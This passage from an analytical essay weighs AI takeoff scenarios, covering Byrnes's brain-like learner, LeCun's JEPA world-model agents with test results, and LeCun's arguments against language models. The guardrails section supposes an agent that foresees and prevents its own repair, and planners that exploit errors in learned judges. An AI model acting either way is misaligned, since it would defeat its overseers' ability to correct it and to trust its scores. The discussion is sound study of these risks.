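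As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, tuning to the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. A brain-like learner would not depend on training data in the same way, and its short training runs would let researchers test ideas quickly. He concludes that such a learner would not go through a long series of improvements.

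This weakens Greenblatt's candidate, but Byrnes calls the history of language models only modest evidence and notes that he has never trained one. The factors in his breakdown are guesses chosen to fit the total. The finding about scale can also count against him, because if the most valuable ideas of the past decade showed their full worth only in large models, a small group might test the right algorithm on a toy problem and see nothing special. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that such algorithms could be part of a plausible argument either for or against a rapid takeoff driven by software.

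Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. This is narrower than Byrnes's scenario, which allows up to two years. Greenblatt puts the chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress at 10% before AIs can fully automate AI research, and at 20% at any time before extreme superintelligence. He also counts the huge investment in AI as evidence for a gradual takeoff, because people who expected a basement project did not predict that investment.

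Byrnes's claim that so little work would remain is the least supported part of his scenario. He has shown that no known obstacle has to slow that work, but he hasn't ruled out unknown ones, and researchers usually discover what is difficult about a technology by trying to build it.

### Human data as a smoother path

Greenblatt expects that developers would add imitation, which would affect the speed of takeoff as well as safety. He suggests training the new algorithm on the best human data, using 10^26 FLOP. The hybrid would be useful earlier, companies would sell it, and its abilities would rise more gradually.

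Byrnes doubts this would work. Suppose Alice hears Bob make a remark she does not understand. She would normally ask what he meant. If a device in her brain made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation arose, it would probably make them harder for her to understand. Byrnes adds that a hybrid no better than a language model would not affect his claim, which concerns only the time after a system has done something language models cannot.

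Greenblatt replied that the brain's algorithm does not have to imitate in this mechanical way. Developers only need to find some use for human data, and language models show how much such data can contribute. This position seems stronger, because a company could start with a language model that already works.

At the end of their exchange, Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs before DeepMind's AlphaGo. Those programs were decent players until a new method far surpassed them. This analogy supports Greenblatt's position. He pointed out that if it holds, language models would automate much human work before a new kind of AI overtook them, and the new kind would use vast computing resources over a year or two. The jump could still be abrupt, but the world would have changed a great deal beforehand, and a large company would probably build the new AI.

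### How close the brain is to the limit

Some critics argue that the brain already computes about as efficiently as physics allows, so nobody should expect an algorithm on a cheap chip to far outperform it. This is a good objection to Yudkowsky, who once wrote that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, a computer chip from 1982. It is a weaker objection to Byrnes, who thinks the brain's algorithm could be improved by perhaps a factor of two. His scenario requires a chip to match a brain, after which the advantage comes from speed, size and copying. The chip can also use more energy than a brain. A gaming card uses roughly twenty times as much power, but the extra electricity costs only a few cents an hour.

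A more specific problem is that chips and brains suit different kinds of calculation. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* pointed out that an RTX 4090 reaches 10^14 operations a second only when it multiplies large, densely filled tables of numbers. Few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment, and a graphics card handles such sparse calculations much less efficiently.

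Memory could be a problem too. Another reader calculated that a network with one parameter for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take up 100 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Even with 100 times fewer parameters and only two bits for each, it would need about 250 gigabytes, while the best gaming card of 2025 had 32. Byrnes had argued in 2023 that the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) of learned information, far less than its number of synapses would suggest. That much would fit on one card, but nobody knows how to find those bits or whether a network could learn while storing so little.

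A single gaming card would therefore probably not be enough, but much of the scenario does not depend on it. Ten H100s together have 800 gigabytes of memory, enough for the reader's smaller network. If Byrnes has underestimated the compute a hundredfold, training would take 2×10^24 FLOP and cost about $1 million. Most hobbyists and university groups could not afford that, but thousands of companies could, and the run would still use only a fifth of the compute set by the EU threshold.

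## World-model agents: how they predict and plan

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has proposed an agent with much the same parts as Byrnes's brain-like learner. Both would predict the results of possible actions before choosing one. But LeCun's agent would learn about the world mostly from observation and only a little from reward, and programmers would write its goals as scores for it to keep low. LeCun doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence. He thinks an agent of this kind could, and that it would be easier to control. He published the design in 2022, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, and has since founded a company, AMI Labs.

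### The six modules

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) divides the agent into six modules. Suppose the agent is driving a car towards a junction. The configurator prepares the other modules for the task. The perception module estimates the state of the road from the cameras. The world model estimates what the cameras missed and predicts what could happen next, including the result of each action the car might take. Another car may or may not stop at its sign, so the world model has to represent several possible futures.

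The cost module reduces each predicted future to one number, which LeCun calls discomfort. Part of this number, the intrinsic cost, comes from rules that the designers write and learning never changes. It covers immediate harms, such as damage to the car. The rest comes from the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost and carries out the first one. The short-term memory records states and costs. In Byrnes's terms, the intrinsic cost is a reward function with the sign reversed.

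Much of this was a sketch. Meta AI listed several things that still had to be defined, including how to train the critic and build the configurator. Later papers by LeCun and his colleagues have focused on the world model.

### Predicting codes instead of pixels

A model that predicted every pixel of the next camera image would have to guess the position of each leaf on a roadside tree, which is both unpredictable and irrelevant to driving. LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A neural network called an encoder turns each image into a code, a list of numbers much shorter than the image. Another network, the predictor, takes the present code and an action and guesses the next code. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use a simple version:

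z_t = encoder(image at time t)

ẑ_{t+1} = predictor(z_t, a_t)

prediction loss = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖²

Here a_t is the action, ẑ_{t+1} is the predicted code and z_{t+1} is the code of the image that follows. The loss is the squared distance between these two codes. Suppose a code has only two numbers, which happen to track the position of a block. The agent pushes the block. The predictor outputs (2.5, 1.0), but the next image has the code (2.4, 1.2). The loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, and training adjusts both networks to reduce it.

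Training can also bring this loss to zero through what researchers call collapse. If the encoder gives every image the code (0, 0), for example, the predictor is always right but the codes contain no information. Contrastive methods prevent collapse by training the networks on mismatched pairs of images as well, but long codes require too many mismatched pairs. LeCun prefers to add terms to the loss that keep the codes informative. One such method, VICReg, makes each number in the code vary by a minimum amount across images and discourages the numbers from duplicating one another.

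LeWorldModel needs only one extra term:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × SIGReg(Z)

SIGReg measures how far a batch of codes, Z, differs from a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Collapse brings a large penalty because identical codes are nothing like a bell curve. The codes have 192 dimensions, too many to test directly, so the method projects them onto 1,024 random lines and checks for a bell curve along each one. Researchers need to tune only one setting, the weight λ, compared with six in the closest earlier method.

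To give the trained agent a task, someone shows it a picture of the goal. The encoder turns the picture into a goal code, z_g, and the agent looks for the H actions that minimise

cost = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

where ẑ_H is the code predicted after the last action. The agent draws many random action sequences, runs each through the predictor, keeps those that end nearest the goal, and draws new ones similar to them. If the goal code is (3, 1), a plan predicted to end at (2.5, 1.0) costs 0.25, while one predicted to end at (2.9, 1.3) costs 0.10 and is the better starting point. After several rounds the agent carries out the first action or two, takes a new picture and plans again. It has to replan often because prediction errors grow with every imagined step.

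Nobody could plan a journey to Paris one muscle movement at a time, so LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, proposes a hierarchy of world models. The top level predicts in large steps and plans to get to the airport. The level below takes the airport as its goal and plans to go down to the street and find a taxi. LeWorldModel has no such hierarchy, and Maes and colleagues say it can plan only over short horizons.

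### Models that generate pictures

Other developers use the term "world model" for systems that generate images. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates worlds that a user can move around in, as in a video game. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model trained on text, images, video and 3D data. Given a single photograph, Atlas can generate views of the scene from any angle, inventing whatever the photograph doesn't show. It can make videos up to a minute long, and robotics engineers can use it to turn recordings of real places into simulations.

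LeCun said in 2024 that generative architectures do not work for images, because they have to predict every detail. That is hard to maintain as a general claim now that Atlas can keep a scene consistent from many angles, but it has better support as a claim about planning. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) compared two kinds of model at planning a robot arm's movements on a single gaming graphics card. Cosmos, a video generator, took four minutes to choose each action. Meta's V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, though it considered ten times as many candidates in each round. V-JEPA 2 picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, while Cosmos never did. The comparison was not entirely even, since the team had built V-JEPA 2 and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos.

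Generated pictures have one safety advantage, since people can see what the model predicts. A JEPA code is only a list of numbers. Maes and colleagues trained another network to turn LeWorldModel's codes back into images. The images showed the general layout of a scene but did not fully preserve details such as the angle of the robot's gripper.

### Tests on robot arms

Meta trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. It first trained an encoder with a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding parts of each clip and making the system predict the codes of the hidden parts. It then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated remotely. This data included the arm's movements but not what the operators were trying to do or whether they succeeded.

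Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms of the same type in two laboratories that were not in the training data. They compared it with Octo, which learns by imitation and whose training had included more than a million robot recordings. Success rates, averaged over ten attempts per task in each laboratory, were:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
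| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The gaps for the cup are too large to be luck, even with only twenty attempts. However, people did part of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied one picture of the object in the gripper and another of the object near its destination, and the system switched goals after a fixed number of steps. They also tried different camera positions until they found one that worked. Without the intermediate pictures, the system would need longer plans, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

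### What the models learn and where they fail

Most of the 2026 papers by LeCun's collaborators use small simulated worlds. In Push-T, a common test, the agent must push a T-shaped block into a given position on a flat canvas. LeWorldModel, which has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours, can plan a move in under a second. Its prediction error jumps when an object teleports but does not rise significantly when an object changes colour, so it has learned some physics.

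In late May, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved when this kind of training recovers the real variables behind the images, such as positions and angles. Their theorem covers a world in which each variable follows a bell curve, is independent of the others and drifts according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × η

where z is its present value, z′ its next value and η random noise. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely one moment resembles the next. If training pulls successive codes together while keeping them Gaussian, the best possible codes are the true variables, apart from a rotation. Distorted codes do worse because they resemble their successors less. A code that follows a variable in a straight line has a correlation of ρ with the next code, while one that follows a quadratic pattern has only ρ², and a cubic pattern ρ³. With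 ρ at 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73.

The paper also proves that, among worlds with this kind of steady random drift, the guarantee holds only for bell curves. In tests on images of a simulated arm with two joints, the joint angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the codes when the joints drifted at random as the theorem requires, but never more than half when the images came from an agent pursuing goals. Recordings of working robots also show purposeful behaviour, so the guarantee may not apply to the data that developers most want to use.

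Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (May 2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, found that small visual changes can make an agent's plans fail. LeWorldModel solved 94% of the standard Push-T tasks, compared with 75% for an imitation learner, but the imitation learner did better on a task with a cube, at 84% to 72%. In a separate robustness test, LeWorldModel succeeded in 50.8% of attempts under normal conditions, 12% when the researchers changed the agent's colour, and 6% when they changed the colour of the canvas. A household robot with this weakness could fail when the colours in a room change.

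Developers might not be able to predict such failures from the model's prediction error, because successful and failed plans had similar errors. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reports a stronger mismatch, in which the largest improvement in prediction brought the smallest improvement in planning. A planner feeds the predictor's output back into it for many steps, often in situations that the training data barely covered.

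### Learning after deployment

One remedy is to let the model keep learning while it works. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) gives the example of a robot that meets new lighting or an object lighter than expected. In *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), the agent plans, acts, compares the result with its prediction and makes one small correction to its networks before planning again. This adds at most 0.03 seconds per plan.

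In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on only 1,000 recordings of a single shape. It succeeded in 28.1% of attempts with its parameters frozen and in 60.8% with corrections. A frozen model trained on 16 times as many recordings succeeded in 43.5%. In unfamiliar mazes, the success rate rose from 53.3% to 78.7% with the best choice of layers to update. Corrections helped less when the researchers coloured the block red, perhaps because the model used colour to tell objects apart.

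All these tests took place in simulation, and the model returned to its original state after every episode. *JEPA-TTT* (October 2026) describes a method that keeps what it learns. In a version of Push-T that rotated the agent's actions, the frozen model scored 0.08, AdaJEPA 0.12 and the new method 0.49. *Adapt for Planning, not Just Prediction* (2026) corrects the model based on what the planner needs as well as on prediction error. Wang and colleagues conclude that world models should continue training after deployment. Continued training would make robots more useful, but developers would learn less from tests before release, as with brain-like AGI.

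### The dispute over guardrails

LeCun says that objective-driven agents would be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". The planner in his 2024 lecture minimises

total cost = task cost + guardrail costs at every predicted step

The guardrail costs are fixed terms that penalise harm. Suppose a kitchen robot holding a knife can go straight past a child, with a task cost of 1 and a guardrail cost of 100, or take a detour, with a task cost of 3 and no guardrail cost. It takes the detour because the total cost is lower, however much its owner wants the task done. By contrast, a language model has only a trained tendency to be careful, which a clever prompt may get around.

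Byrnes agrees that separate modules are useful to safety researchers, who would know where the world model and the critic are and what each does. But Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the design leads to a controllable and kind AI only if someone works out what to write in the intrinsic cost, which nobody knows how to do. A programmer can define the distance between a blade and a body, but not kindness or honesty. Developers could train a network on labelled examples to score how well the agent treats people, but the planner would exploit the network's errors, as it would with any learned judge. In Byrnes's example, the network might give the highest score when drugged people deliriously thank the AI.

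Planners may already be exploiting errors in learned models. An agent called TD-MPC2 solved only 12% of Push-T tasks after training on fixed recordings. Maes and colleagues suspect that it chose actions unlike any in the recordings and that its model mispredicted the results. Guardrails would have the same weakness because they apply to predicted states. For example, if the model fails to predict that a knife will touch a child, the guardrail adds no penalty.

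The guardrail also needs codes that contain the right information. A JEPA encoder may discard whatever is hard to predict, and a person's distress may be hard to predict. Even when the information is there, each number in the code can mix several physical factors. *DSReg* (2026) notes that this is a problem for a monitor meant to track only one factor, and offers a training method that separates them. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) works out when learning from actions can also separate them. Both could make it easier to write guardrails about distance or speed, but neither explains how to write one about kindness.

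Learning after deployment makes the problem worse. When a reader pointed out that the intrinsic cost might take codes as its input, Byrnes asked how it could stay fixed while the codes kept changing. AdaJEPA raises this problem in practice because it updates the last layers of the encoder, so the same scene can get a different code later in the task. Another commenter suggested that the world model should learn slowly enough for guardrails and people to keep up, perhaps changing little in any five-year period. Robotics researchers, however, want their models to adapt within seconds. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes other changes to the design.

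LeCun treats safety as an engineering problem like that of aircraft or cars. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, by Ivan Vendrov, makes a similar comparison with self-driving cars, whose developers can test each part separately but need enormous amounts of testing to learn how the parts behave together. This engineering approach suits a robot that people can switch off and repair, but it would work far less well if the agent could foresee the repair and prevent it, as Byrnes fears.

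LeCun's argument therefore works for physical harms that a programmer can measure, as long as the predictions are accurate. Otherwise, Byrnes has the better argument. The experiments don't settle the disagreement, because the planners in V-JEPA 2, LeWorldModel and AdaJEPA minimise only the distance to a goal image and have no guardrail objectives.

### Who has the data, and what outsiders would see

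Video is plentiful, but most of it doesn't record the actions that caused what it shows. V-JEPA 2 was trained on over a million hours of ordinary video but less than 62 hours of video paired with a robot's movements. Sensor recordings that include actions are scarce, and makers of robots and self-driving cars collect them whenever their machines are running. In a scenario, the company or country with the most machines in use might improve its agents fastest, and characters might compete for factories and for access to homes and workplaces.

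Chips have mattered less so far. Assran and colleagues estimated that training their largest model entirely at full resolution would take 60 years on one A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. They cut this about eightfold by starting with shorter, lower-resolution clips. Even if the chip always ran at full speed, the shortened training would take about 7×10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. A more capable agent would presumably need much more compute.

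AMI Labs is the company most closely tied to LeCun's design, and *AdaJEPA* lists it as an affiliation of both LeCun and Wang. World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li co-founded in 2024, announced on 28 September 2026 that it had agreed to join the chip company AMD, where Li will be chief scientist (World Labs, 2026). It said it needed to grow and to be closer to the hardware, and it expects the sale to close by the end of the year if regulators approve. Meta, Google DeepMind and Nvidia have also built world models, which large laboratories can combine with language models. Meta's team connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, and the combined system got the best results for its size on several tests of video understanding.

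The agent's goals would come from whoever writes its cost functions. LeCun calls guardrails immutable, but this only prevents the agent from changing them, and its owner still could. A government or a thief with a copy of the system could delete the guardrails and supply a new goal without retraining anything. A scenario could therefore include a disaster in which the AI does exactly what its cost functions specify.

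Warning signs would probably appear first in robotics. Outsiders could watch for a robot that does a long chore in an unfamiliar house without being given pictures of the intermediate steps, or one that copes with new colours and lighting. Even mediocre robots can be worth buying, so the public would see early versions, and manufacturing more would take time. People would therefore have much more notice than in Byrnes's scenario of a basement project. But a world model could also learn to predict software, where actions are keystrokes and recordings are easy to collect. An agent using such a model might become dangerous before any robot could do simple chores.

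## The claim that language models do not lead to human-level AI

World-model agents would matter much less to a scenario if language models reached human-level AI first. LeCun has long said that language models won't reach it, most famously in a tweet of 4 February 2023, *On the highway towards Human-Level AI, Large Language Model is an off-ramp*. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he admitted that he was surprised by how well the models worked, but said that making them bigger and giving them more data would not produce human intelligence.

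LeCun's wording became harsher. While still at Meta he called a language model "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end", as quoted by OODA Loop. In 2025 he was advising researchers not to work on language models, though Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* also records him making a narrower claim that year, that "just scaling up" would not be enough. In April 2026 he told an audience that an industry worth hundreds of billions was counting on these models to reach human level, and that this was "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In October he still argued that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and act in the physical world, as Jo (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*.

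LeCun now has a company to promote, but he held this view while his employer was building language models of its own.

### Three claims in one

The off-ramp image covers three claims. One is that language models will reach a ceiling and stop improving. A New York Times interview, excerpted in New Savanna's *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026), reports LeCun's view that they "can get only so powerful".

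Another version of the claim is that language models may keep improving but will always lack some vital ability. LeCun made this argument in *AI for the Real World*, with Gamble, an investor in his company. He said language models are useful and work well for coding and mathematics, where reasoning is mostly manipulating symbols, but will never manage everyday common sense or planning.

The remaining claim is that language models divert effort from more promising approaches. In the Times interview, LeCun complained of a "herd effect" in Silicon Valley that leaves little room for such approaches, and said that more creative Chinese companies could reach human-level AI first. The claim could be true even if language models could keep improving without limit, because another route might still be faster.

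LeCun supports these claims with four main arguments.

### What a four-year-old has seen

In his Harvard lecture of March 2024, LeCun compared a language model's training data with what a small child sees. A model of that time learned from about 10^13 tokens (words or parts of words). At two bytes each, that makes 2 × 10^13 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and about two million nerve fibres connect the eyes to the brain. If each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, the child has received

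16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

or more than 50 times as much as the model.

LeCun has since changed the numbers. In July 2025 he claimed only that the child had taken in as much data as the biggest models, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. He told Gamble that each fibre carries about one byte a second, which reduces the child's total to roughly 10^14 bytes, and that a modern model is trained on about the same amount of text. The fiftyfold gap has disappeared, partly because developers use more text and partly because LeCun cut one of his estimates tenfold. He still concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

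The obvious reply is that bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, because most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment before, while text contains what people thought worth writing down. People born blind also grow up with normal intelligence. And developers now train many models on images and sound as well as text, and then with reinforcement learning.

Work on video models, LeCun's own field, gives another reason for doubt. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on over 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, yet it failed to pick up a box and place it correctly about a third of the time. A child must have some advantage besides the amount of visual data, perhaps a better way of learning or the freedom to touch things and see what happens. That would support LeCun's view that today's methods are missing something, but it counts against his video models as well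 as language models.

### Mistakes that pile up

A language model writes one token at a time. LeCun argued in the same lecture that if each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.001, about 37% of 1,000-token answers are correct, but at 10,000 tokens only about one in 22,000 is. LeCun said that fixing this would require a major redesign.

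The formula is correct if every token has the same chance of error and no error can be undone. But a model can find and correct its mistakes. If it corrects 99% of them, the effective error rate falls to 0.00001, and about 90% of the 10,000-token answers are right.

Language models' rate of uncorrected mistakes seems to have fallen sharply since the lecture in March 2024. In METR's tests, the length of the software tasks that leading models complete about half the time grew 180-fold between that month and February 2026. According to the formula, a model gets half its answers right when they are about 0.69/e tokens long. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the length of the task, the rate of uncorrected mistakes must have fallen about 180-fold.

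Models now write out their reasoning and reread it, run the programs they write, and often produce several attempts and choose between them. LeCun accepts in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that generating many answers and picking the best is a form of search, though a "very primitive" one, and he says that a system that does this is no longer a "pure" language model. He described written reasoning to Gamble as a very inefficient workaround. It may well be inefficient, but it can still get to the answer, and companies have been willing to pay for it.

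Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude is an extreme case, at 17 million lines. If each line had had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error that nobody could correct, the chance of a valid proof would have been about 1 in 24 million. Checking the proof by computer made it possible to correct errors. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months.

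LeCun's argument is therefore much stronger for work that nobody can check quickly. A bad decision about a company's strategy may go unnoticed for a year, and by then many other decisions depend on it.

### Learning to drive in 20 hours

LeCun often points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. In 2024 he contrasted this with the lack of "Level 5" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere in any conditions. By February 2026 he was also saying that we don't have cars that can "teach themselves to drive in 20 hours" (Gairola 2026, *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*).

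Cars can drive themselves, though. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis give more than half a million rides a week. The company analysed over 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. The taxis are still not Level 5. In November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a closed construction zone and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, whose purpose an ordinary teenager would probably have understood.

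Waymo's record is not evidence against the point about speed of learning. A learner driving at 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles in 20 hours. Waymo's cars have driven 450,000 times as far without a driver, and they still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid. But the teenager has also spent 17 years watching objects move and guessing what people will do next, and those years should count as training by LeCun's own account of what children learn from seeing.

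It is also unclear how much slow learning matters. A company has to train an AI driver only once and can then copy it into every car. But fast learning is essential for jobs where every case is new or there are few examples to learn from.

The argument concerns machine learning in general, not just language models, and LeCun's alternative has not yet passed the test either.

### Othello boards and New York streets

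LeCun's most direct argument is that language models have no world model. He told Gamble that they are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. Two experiments with small networks, built like language models and trained from scratch, give conflicting evidence on this point.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. They did not show the network a board or tell it the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves almost every time. They then trained a second network, called a probe, to work out the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was right about 98% of the time.

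To test whether the network used this information, the researchers altered its activity to represent a disc as the opposite colour. Its predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for positions that could never arise in a real game. The network had built a model of the board and was using it to choose moves.

For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in New York City. The networks almost always gave legal turns. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by these directions, they found streets that do not exist, some at impossible angles. One network found a valid route nearly every time, but its success rate fell to about two-thirds when the researchers forced detours by closing 1% of the streets. Networks trained on random journeys performed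 better with detours than those trained only on efficient routes.

The Othello result refutes the absolute claim that predicting text-like sequences cannot produce a world model. The New York result supports the weaker but still worrying claim that a network can perform almost perfectly with an inaccurate map, and its users will not find out until the world changes. The difference between the results is probably due largely to the data, since Othello has 64 squares and the network saw millions of games, whereas taxi routes leave much of a city's layout untested.

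LeCun's alternative has a similar weakness, since changing the background colour made most of LeWorldModel's plans fail. Neither experiment shows how good a world model the far larger systems of 2026 have.

### If language models hit a ceiling

So far, benchmark results have gone against the ceiling claim. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls predicting that models would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected. They reached 94% by September. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, shows no slowdown either. Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174, which was above the trend.

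Language models could still reach a limit below human level. LeCun has not attached a date or a score to his claim, so only a language model that matched people at nearly all intellectual work would refute it completely. It would be more useful to predict that progress will stall within, for example, three years. That prediction would be false if much larger training runs kept raising scores on broad measures like Epoch's throughout that time.

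A limit on what language models can do would undermine the scenario in *AI 2027* only if the models reached it before they could take over AI research. If they stalled that early, huge data centres would be underused and many researchers would be looking for a new idea. Whoever found one could buy a great deal of computing power cheaply and use it at once. A writer might therefore follow a decade of slow progress with a very sudden takeoff, so the slow progress would not show that advanced AI was still far off.

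### If they always lack something

Byrnes holds the second claim, that language models will keep improving but always lack something vital. His 2023 argument assumed that language models would "plateau", a word he said he regretted when he tried to clarify the claim in June 2026. Chess engines have not plateaued, he wrote, since each new version of Stockfish crushes the last, but they are not going to take over the world. On a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, a chess engine would stay at 50% however strong it became. Language models might likewise keep getting better at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more.

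This version is compatible with the rising scores, but it is only useful if its defenders name the missing ability in advance. LeCun's list of missing abilities has changed. In his 2024 lecture he said language models were not good at reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools such as search engines. Two years later he conceded the point on mathematics. He can also set aside a counterexample by saying a system with search or other additions is no longer a pure language model.

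A reader raised much the same problem with Byrnes, asking why it matters whether language models in their original form could reach AGI when developers were obviously going to add large amounts of reinforcement learning in varied settings. Byrnes replied that he counts this training as part of what "language model" now means, and still expects such models to fall short. In particular, he thinks language models will always be worse than people at the research needed to invent a new kind of AI, which is a bolder claim than LeCun's and much easier to test.

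The evidence on open-ended work is mixed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with and without checkable answers. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a project's maintainer would accept an AI's code changes, far below its results on tests with a single right answer. But in *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. It chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. It used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task.

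Byrnes could still be right, because choosing good experiments is different from inventing a new paradigm. His claim would be false if a language model came up with a learning method clearly better than its own without a person supplying the central idea.

LeCun's version of the claim needs a physical test. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he said in July 2026 that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for signals from video and industrial sensors, and that we still have no domestic robots. If a system built mainly on a language model could clear a table and load the dishwasher in a house it had never seen, after a few minutes' practice, it would do what LeCun says any ten-year-old can, and he would have to explain what else was missing.

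The effect on a scenario depends heavily on which ability language models lack. Suppose LeCun is right, and they are excellent at code and mathematics but very poor at physical tasks such as cooking. AI research consists largely of code and mathematics, so the events of *AI 2027* could unfold much as before until the AIs needed factories, and by then they might have invented a system that understands the physical world. Those events would be prevented only if the models lacked research judgment, as Byrnes believes they do. The world would then have cheap, excellent AI programmers for years, but people would still have to discover the next kind of AI. Safety researchers who had tested only language models might be badly prepared for it.

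### If they crowd out a better route

The claim about diversion is partly true. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into language models, while AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. But a billion dollars is a lot for a company with no product, and David Silver's start-up raised a similar sum. LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* that reaching human-level AI will take "a few conceptual breakthroughs" and is not a matter of scale or engineering resources. If so, the field is short of researchers who are free to try odd ideas, and more money would help only if it bought them that freedom.

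Language models may help the other routes too. Investment in them has paid for chips that any kind of AI can use, and they can write code for other people's experiments. To show that language models are holding the field back overall, LeCun would need some evidence that an alternative does better with comparable support. The claim would look wrong if several well-funded alternatives still lost to language models after years of work, even at planning physical actions. Finding out will take a while. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* puts the median date for AMI Labs' first public release at May 2028, and gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a real benchmark by 2028.

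In a scenario where the claim is true, today's leaders have invested in the wrong approach and a newcomer overtakes them. Byrnes imagines a small group reaching superintelligence before anyone notices. LeCun thinks a small group working in secret could not solve the problem, because it requires ideas from the whole scientific community. He told an audience at Brown that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced that they were on a good path. If he is right, outsiders could follow the new approach in published papers for years, and governments that had watched only the largest language-model companies would have time to start watching others.

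## Neurosymbolic systems

LeCun would replace language models with another kind of neural network. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, agrees that language models are not enough, but thinks they lack symbols, meaning explicit rules, programs and facts that a computer handles exactly as written. AI researchers were already using symbols in the 1950s, and Marcus wants to combine them with neural networks. In 2026 language models used with a symbolic proof checker settled famous open problems in mathematics, so it is debatable whether this is still a separate route from language models.

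### What symbols add

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, shows that a basic neural network can fail to learn a rule as simple as "copy the input". He describes a network trained to copy even binary numbers, such as 0010 and 1010, which all end in 0. The network copies other even numbers correctly but typically turns 1111 into 1110, because the last digit was always 0 in training. Adding more layers doesn't help.

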